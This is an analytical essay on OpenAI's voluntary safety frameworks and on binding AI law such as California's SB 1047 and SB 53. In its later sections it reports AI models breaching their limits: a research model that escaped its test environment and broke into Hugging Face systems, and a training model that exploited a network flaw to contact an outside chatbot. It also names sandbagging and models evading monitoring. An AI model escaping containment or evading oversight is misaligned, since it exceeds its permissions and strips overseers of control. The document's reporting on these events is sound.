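# OpenAI's Stance on Voluntary Frameworks versus Binding AI Safety Law

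## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and which of its promises the law can enforce

Since December 2023, OpenAI has had its own written rules for dangerous AI capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework. Over the same period, legislators in California, Washington and Brussels have written or proposed their own rules. OpenAI has opposed some of these, asked governments to override others or to accept agreements it had already signed as substitutes, and in 2026 called for mandatory federal rules. The underlying disagreement is about whether an AI company or a government should hold the company to its safety promises.

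OpenAI's rules and the laws both concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Legislators need a threshold that courts can apply, so they usually base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

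A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. The company writes it, can normally rewrite it, and mostly checks its own compliance. A breach damages the company's reputation and perhaps leads some staff to leave. A legislature writes a legal duty, the company cannot amend it, and an official can investigate and seek a fine. California's SB 53 combines the two by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company still chooses much of the wording, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company departs from it.

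Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject, and Congress could use it to make SB 53 unenforceable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Developers of general-purpose models may sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, which are mandatory whether or not they sign.

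### From test result to release decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself). To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also studies other risks, which it calls "Research Categories", without setting thresholds for them. These include sandbagging, where a model underperforms on safety tests.

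Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier. In biology, for instance, it can give real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of route to severe harm, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. For self-improvement, the Critical threshold depends partly on speed. One sign that a model has reached it is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

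OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have security controls in place while developing it. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The document's most far-reaching promise is that OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified controls that meet the Critical standard.

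OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study with human experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which sets out each way the harm could happen, the safeguard against it, how well that safeguard works, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

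OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive appoints its members and chair, and he or a person he designates makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors is the only internal check that does not depend on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants it, and "when available and feasible".

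### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The December 2023 version had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI scored each model a second time with its safeguards on. It could deploy a model only if that second score was medium or lower. Version 2 drops the two lower levels and the second scoring, which OpenAI now calls a "flawed approach". The criticism is partly right, because a model trained to refuse will score as harmless until someone finds a way around the refusals. The Safeguards Report is also more serious work than a rerun of the same test. But the new rule depends on whether OpenAI's leaders believe they have "sufficiently minimized" a risk, rather than on a score, so an outsider will find a breach much harder to demonstrate.

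OpenAI also changed its risk categories. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list, arguing that nobody can study weapons development properly outside classified settings. It split the old "model autonomy" category, continuing to track self-improvement closely but demoting models' ability to act alone for long periods, or to copy themselves and resist shutdown. It also gave safety drills a lower priority.

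OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It reasoned that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. That is probably right as the definition is written, because an election can be manipulated without killing thousands of people, but OpenAI wrote the definition and can change it.

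### When a rival is less careful

Section 4.3 of version 2 deals with what OpenAI calls marginal risk, the danger its own model adds when other dangerous models already exist. Suppose a rival releases a model with High biological capability as a free download, and users strip out its weak refusals within days. OpenAI offers a model of similar ability with trained refusals, automatic blocking of dangerous requests, and identity checks for the riskiest uses. An attacker can now avoid those safeguards by using the rival's model. OpenAI's safeguards therefore protect people less than they did, but they still get in the way of vaccine researchers.

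In this situation, OpenAI allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". For biology, it could perhaps drop the identity checks and keep the refusals, but its cybersecurity rules would not change. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

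The obvious objection is that this invites a race to the bottom, with the least careful company setting the standard for everyone. OpenAI anticipated the objection and offers the last condition as its answer, which works up to a point. Suppose OpenAI is at 8 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and the rival is at 2. OpenAI may drop to 3, and so may a third company with the same clause, but neither may drop to 1, so standards can't keep spiraling down. However, the condition does not stop every careful developer from settling just above the careless one, and each could argue that its own step had added little risk. The requirement not to raise overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

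A rival's weak safeguards could also lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards for a particular release without invoking section 4.3 or having to announce it. Under section 4.2, which contains no duty to announce anything, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards, when it decides in the ordinary way whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

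### Two tests of how far the text binds

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues (2025) examine what version 2 of the framework requires of OpenAI, what it encourages and what it allows. They found that it calls for evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and leaves the chief executive free to deploy even very dangerous systems. Their claim that it guarantees no mitigation is hard to fault, since the appendix lets the chief executive accept remaining risk and act without the advisory group. But their method measures what the text allows OpenAI to do, and OpenAI could still keep promises that the text leaves it free to break.

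In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, challenged OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a new programming model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required at that level, and had thereby broken SB 53, which had taken effect in January. OpenAI denied any breach, saying the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also showed long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that this model had not shown it.

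The dispute is about one table in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For High cybersecurity capability, the column of required safeguards calls for protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition attached. The neighboring column, on risks, has a passage about models that could evade OpenAI's own monitoring, which begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI interpreted that condition as applying to the required safeguards too.

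That reading is possible, but the plain wording favors the Midas Project. In an appendix, OpenAI also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate, which suggests that a model's lack of autonomy belongs in a safeguards report as an argument and doesn't excuse OpenAI from writing one. If so, the two sides are closer than they sound, since OpenAI might have met the requirement by making the same argument in such a report. Neither side can settle the question. The Midas Project's claim is still an allegation, and only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53.

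### A separate document for the law

Since May 2026, such an argument would be about a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published it that month and designates it as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI also kept the older Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described that policy as "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

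| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework since April 2025 | Included, with no worked-out risk tiers |
| Use inside OpenAI | Safeguards before large-scale internal use (High cybersecurity) and during development (Critical) | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |
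| Changes | Leadership decides on the advisory group's advice; no deadline for telling the public | Material changes go to the board committee; OpenAI publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days |
| A rival's weak safeguards | Section 4.3 | No such clause |

The legal document is stricter on some points. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count as a catastrophe under it but fall far short of one under the Preparedness Framework. The EU code also names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so European law has restored a subject that OpenAI had dropped from its own list. So far, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no threshold, and argues that monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand.

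The strictest commitments are in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent to its order to halt development at the Critical level. The closest provision lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Governance Framework also lacks the disputed line about misalignment safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, though it describes that capability in almost the same words. The Midas Project's complaint relied on that line, so it would need to rely on a different sentence if the group made it again today.

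The Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, omits the marginal-risk clause. This seems to help safety in one respect, because OpenAI has not reserved a right there to weaken its safeguards when a careless rival does, but the document also omits the conditions on doing so. If OpenAI relaxed its biological safeguards and told nobody, it would be breaking section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. To bring a case, the attorney general would have to show that the weaker safeguards left a risk above the "acceptable" level in the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI also judges whether a risk is acceptable.

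The two documents are not entirely separate. OpenAI says they "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. A lawyer could argue that this brings the appendix under SB 53. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would take a legal risk if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it. However, OpenAI can amend the Preparedness Framework and then follow the new version.

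### The rules since August 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company had no plans to release escaped a test environment meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The case shows why the table's row about internal use matters. A research model under test has not been released to customers, and it is unclear whether it falls under the "some cases" of internal use in the Frontier Governance Framework.

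The Critical threshold had its first real test a month later, on August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned run. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its stronger models, which uses roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Some Astra work continued in the most secure environments, and much of the rest stayed paused until staff could move it there.

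OpenAI slowed down at real expense, which is more than a reader of Coggins and colleagues might have expected. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cited an earlier case of the framework "biting" in June, when OpenAI tightened its controls as its models neared the top threshold for biology. The outlet doubted that such restraint would survive commercial pressure. OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise to halt, because the wording requires a halt only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate controls.

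In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by September 1, 2026, when it designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, citing the April 2025 version. Four weeks later it was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices. The April 2025 version, Version 2, therefore appears to remain in force, supplemented by a growing set of later practices. Who applies it is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

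The most ambitious of the newer ideas is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework asks for a Safeguards Report before deployment, whereas the proposal would require documentation much earlier, while the model is still in training.

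OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's current practice. A model moves from research to staff use to public release, and each step requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the evidence of safety falls short, it may stop training or withhold a release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee keep their roles. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

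In August OpenAI wrote that when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On September 20 a model in training found a flaw in the network setup and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff overran the company's own limit by about two hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. It had set the 30-minute limit in a post on its website, and its Frontier Governance Framework of May contains no similar limit.

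## The August 2024 letter against California's SB 1047

Fifteen months before OpenAI opposed California's bill, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for stricter rules. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. He also proposed tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed" and audits by independent experts, according to a transcript at HygoNews. GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest language models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

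Six days later, Altman and two co-founders wrote about more distant systems in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable" than a system of roughly human ability. They argued that any superintelligence project above a threshold of capability or computing power would eventually need to answer to an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start meeting such requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The founders said developers of models below "a significant capability threshold" should not face licenses or audits, and they compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies.

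OpenAI could therefore oppose a state law on the next generation of models without contradicting the post, but its opposition is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. SB 1047 required the testing and outside audits he had asked for, but not the license he had also proposed.

### What the bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed in late August covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds.

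The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Other similarly serious harms also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

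SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to stop the training and shut down every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, it would have had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

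Developers also had a general duty to take "reasonable care". A court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. This comparison was a weakness because carelessness across the industry would have made the standard easier to meet.

OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, then in its December 2023 version, already promised some of this.

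| Duty in SB 1047 | OpenAI's framework at the time |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol and implement it as written | Published, but OpenAI could change it or depart from it |
| Test for catastrophic capabilities before release | Promised |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Promised in other terms: no release if risk stayed above medium with safeguards on |
| Be able to shut down training and all copies under the developer's control | A promise to stop developing a model whose risk stayed critical, but no shutdown capability |
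| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report | Outside audits, on a schedule OpenAI would choose |
| Send the attorney general a signed compliance statement every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | New |
| Let staff report dangers to the state without retaliation | New |
| Face lawsuits by the attorney general | New |

The whistleblower provision went beyond existing law, which mainly protected employees who reported violations of state law (The Markup, 2024). Under SB 1047, an employee with reasonable cause to think a model was dangerous could go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner even if the employer had broken no law.

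The attorney general could sue over a violation and seek a court order to stop it. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but they applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Legislators had narrowed this part in August at the suggestion of Anthropic, a rival AI company. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The final text was somewhat broader, allowing fines for an imminent threat and court orders even without harm.

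### What Kwon argued

On August 21, OpenAI (2024) sent a letter objecting to the bill to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it. The letter, signed by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has as its main premise that catastrophic risks are a matter of national security. Kwon wrote that federal bodies, including the US AI Safety Institute and the defense and intelligence agencies, have the knowledge to manage the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He objected that the bill instead gave enforcement and compliance work to California's attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models. He also argued that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks, every government would have less expertise.

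This is the letter's best argument, because judging whether a model really helps someone build a weapon can take classified knowledge that a state prosecutor is unlikely to have. But the bill assigned the testing to the developer and the yearly check to an auditor, and the board's job was to approve regulations. California would have needed its own weapons experts mainly when a case reached court.

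Kwon's second premise was that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken American influence over global standards. This complaint was common. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also raised it in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom a day later, along with the duplication of federal work, though it worried more about small businesses that use freely available models. Section 22609 of the bill partly addressed the complaint by providing that the bill would not apply where federal law preempted it. Congress could have replaced California's rules once it agreed on its own, but until then companies would have had to comply with whatever the states passed.

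Kwon also predicted in the letter that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". He offered no evidence beyond the warnings of Lofgren and other members of Congress.

Finally, Kwon argued that federal work was already under way. He cited the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills in Congress. He also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he described as including the voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and elsewhere in the letter he correctly said that the commitments came before the order. The mistake matters a little because the order,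 unlike the commitments, imposed some duties.

Kwon would have left states to handle bias in hiring, deepfakes, and help with building data centers and power plants. He said OpenAI supported the intent behind some of SB 1047's provisions, especially its focus on safe development. But under his division of responsibilities, California would not legislate on the risks the bill addressed.

### Wiener and the former employees reply

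Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", and Silicon Republic reported that he also said the company acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Both statements are exaggerated. Kwon objected to enforcement by the attorney general and the board, and enforcement was most of what the bill added to OpenAI's own rules. He endorsed the intent of some core provisions but did not call the core provisions reasonable or implementable.

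Still, Wiener had a point, because Kwon did not discuss the thresholds, the shutdown requirement, the audits or the size of the fines, and he asked for no amendment. His objection would apply to any state law on catastrophic risk, however mild. Anthropic, by contrast, had named the provisions it disliked and won changes.

Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the claim that companies would leave was a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any business serving Californians, wherever it was based. A company therefore couldn't avoid the bill by moving its headquarters to Texas. It might still keep a model out of California altogether, the other possibility Lofgren raised, although giving up that market would be expensive.

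Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and said that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, he also said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". That was a fair description of the testing requirements and the rule against dangerous releases, but the bill went further by requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers, neither of which had a counterpart in OpenAI's framework.

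Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied the day after Kwon's letter. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and legislative leaders, said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. They called the federal measures "woefully inadequate" because none protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They dismissed the prediction of an exodus, recalling that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU's AI Act and then stayed.

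Their best evidence concerned promises OpenAI had already made. They alleged that GPT-4 had been deployed in India in violation of the company's internal safety procedures, and that OpenAI had made departing staff sign away the right to criticize it or risk losing millions of dollars in vested equity. If they were right about India, OpenAI had broken one of its own safety rules and no outside body could do anything about it, which is the gap SB 1047 was supposed to close. Their claim that the company's complaints "don't seem in good faith" was weaker, because a company can sincerely prefer federal law and also benefit from having none.

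OpenAI replied that the two former employees had mischaracterized its position, and referred reporters to Kwon's letter. Earlier that month, when The Markup asked about Kokotajlo's criticisms, a spokesperson had said that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues. Neither reply addressed the former employees' main point, that the federal measures would not have stopped a dangerous release.

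### A veto on other grounds

The legislature passed SB 1047 by roughly three to one in each house. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, mostly for reasons different from OpenAI's. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. The first objection would have been hard for OpenAI to make, because in 2023 it had argued for strict rules above a high threshold and light ones below it.

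Newsom rejected the main premise of Kwon's letter. To those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, he answered "I disagree", and he added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. But he shared the concern for innovation, and had said earlier in September that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. He also cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as the kind of evidence a law should rest on.

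Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, he said that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was nearly true. Biden's executive order required developers to report the training and safety testing of models above 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 1047 used, but it did not prohibit any releases. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

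### The federal measures after 2024

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, five months after Kwon cited it, which ended the reporting duty. The voluntary commitments were a separate agreement, so the revocation did not formally end them, but no federal agency ever had the power to enforce them.

The AI Safety Institute, which both Kwon and Newsom had relied on, continued as CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it to reflect a shift from safety toward rapid growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

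Kwon's main example from Congress was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a basis in law. The bill had support from both parties and from industry, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, saw it as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach. Axios (2024) reported that he tried in committee to replace it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything like it, but no other senator backed him. The committee approved the bill, but Cruz and a few other Republicans then helped keep it out of the annual defense bill, which was its best chance of passing. The last action listed for the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) is the committee's report to the full Senate on December 18, 2024.

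Its sponsors, Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, reintroduced it in February 2026. The new version would have CAISI develop voluntary standards with industry, so it would not require OpenAI to test a model or withhold one. The other two bills Kwon cited were about access to research computing and AI education. He had cited all three as examples of bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but none of them did that. KQED reported that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no committee in Congress had passed anything of comparable scope.

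Some of this work has since moved forward. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put CAISI into law, with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to make the national program for sharing AI research computing permanent, which was the aim of another measure Kwon had cited.

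By October 2026 the Future of AI Innovation Act was still a bill, and Cantwell had proposed a stricter framework. It includes federal standards for frontier models, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The proposal is close to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, but without the license. Cantwell has not yet drafted legislative text, and a committee aide said the penalties, which could be civil or criminal, were undecided.

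## The 2025 push for federal preemption and the letter to Governor Newsom

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied on March 13 with a document signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane (2025) suggested a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership", in which AI companies would give the federal government "learnings and access, where appropriate". In return, they would get "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states.

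The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and federal agencies would set up secure sites for testing. Participants would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection for any information they shared. They would also receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example of such a regulation, although Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier.

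A company could therefore have escaped state safety laws without accepting any federal duty in their place. Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for federal licensing and mandatory testing. Lehane wrote that developers should follow clear technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't", but his preemption plan contained no penalties and gave no agency the power to impose them.

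The plan also covered much less than the figure of 781 bills suggests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a commentary sympathetic to OpenAI, observed that federal preemption could eliminate all of them instantly. That would take a far broader law than the one Lehane described, because the bills covered all kinds of AI and he asked to preempt only rules on frontier model security.

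Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could not grant it alone. At a Senate hearing on May 8, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state AI laws. Altman replied that he was not sure what that meant, but that he liked the idea of a single, light-touch federal approach. Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the year's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium went further than the proposed bargain because it would have restricted the states without asking AI companies even for voluntary cooperation. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

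Six weeks later, OpenAI (2025) published a post introducing a letter to California's governor. The post cited Altman's testimony as support for "consistent federal guidelines" but did not mention the moratorium.

### The letter to Newsom

Lehane, by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, but did not name the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to consider frontier developers compliant with its requirements when they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU Code of Practice) or enter a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. Lawyers call this deemed compliance, because meeting one set of requirements counts as meeting another. Critics of the letter called the arrangement a safe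 harbor.

OpenAI would have qualified in two ways. It had announced the week before that it would sign the EU Code, and it had already agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models for capabilities relevant to national security.

Lehane's first reason was that California would duplicate the EU Code, which already created requirements similar to many the state was considering. The overlap was real, but similar requirements can have different enforcers. His second reason was that federal and European bodies could carry out testing "that a state simply cannot do", because it requires sensitive information and national security expertise. Kwon had made much the same point a year earlier, when he also complained about a patchwork of state laws. The testing argument was weaker against SB 53, which requires California to receive documents and incident reports but not to test anything.

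Lehane also wanted California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear. He warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 law that, in OpenAI's view, had made housing much harder to build. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, called such worries "overblown". He told Fortune that a tiny startup could not afford to train the models the law covers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). But together, Lehane's two requests would have left California with few companies to regulate, because the state would have exempted the small developers and deemed the large ones compliant.

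Lehane's last reason was competition with China. He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their US rivals had to follow inconsistent ones. Chinese companies might ignore a federal safety law too, so this is mainly an argument for keeping regulation light, whether state or federal.

### What two developers would still owe

The letter's central request is easiest to judge against SB 53 as passed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also issue a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

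The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, but employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

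Suppose California had granted Lehane's request as written. One large developer has agreed to let CAISI test its models but has not signed the EU Code. Another has signed the Code but has no agreement with any US agency.

| SB 53 duty | Only a CAISI agreement | Only a signature on the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Owed to nobody | Framework owed to the EU's AI Office, with limited publication |
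| Publish a risk report with each new model | Owed to nobody; CAISI sees the results of its own tests | Information owed to the AI Office; publication largely optional |
| Report serious incidents to California | Not owed, though the agreement might provide for reports to CAISI | Reports owed to European authorities instead |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Only California's older whistleblower law | The same, plus European rules where they apply |
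| Pay penalties for violations | None | The European Commission can fine the developer |

The developer with the CAISI agreement would be free of every duty in SB 53. CAISI would learn something about how useful the model is for weapons or cyberattacks, but it is not a regulator and need not publish what it finds. If the developer ignored its own safety framework, the attorney general would have no grounds to sue. The developer could also withdraw from the agreement, and Lehane did not say whether it would then lose its exemption.

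The developer that signed the Code would still be regulated if it offered the model in Europe, under rules that are in some respects stricter than California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The Code also requires outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. But Californians would have to rely on officials in Brussels to enforce the EU rules. If the developer released a new model in California but not in Europe, the EU's AI Act would not apply to that model, yet signing the Code would still count as compliance in California.

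Safety staff would lose protection at both companies, because California's older law mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. Once the state deemed a developer compliant, an engineer who revealed that it had abandoned its safety framework would no longer be reporting a violation of SB 53. Lehane may have meant his request to cover only safety paperwork, but he wrote no exception for employment law.

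The main problem is the word "or", which lets a developer choose between signing the Code and making an agreement with CAISI. Signing the Code means accepting a long list of European commitments, while an agreement with CAISI may mean little more than giving its staff access to a model, so a developer that wanted to do as little as possible would choose CAISI.

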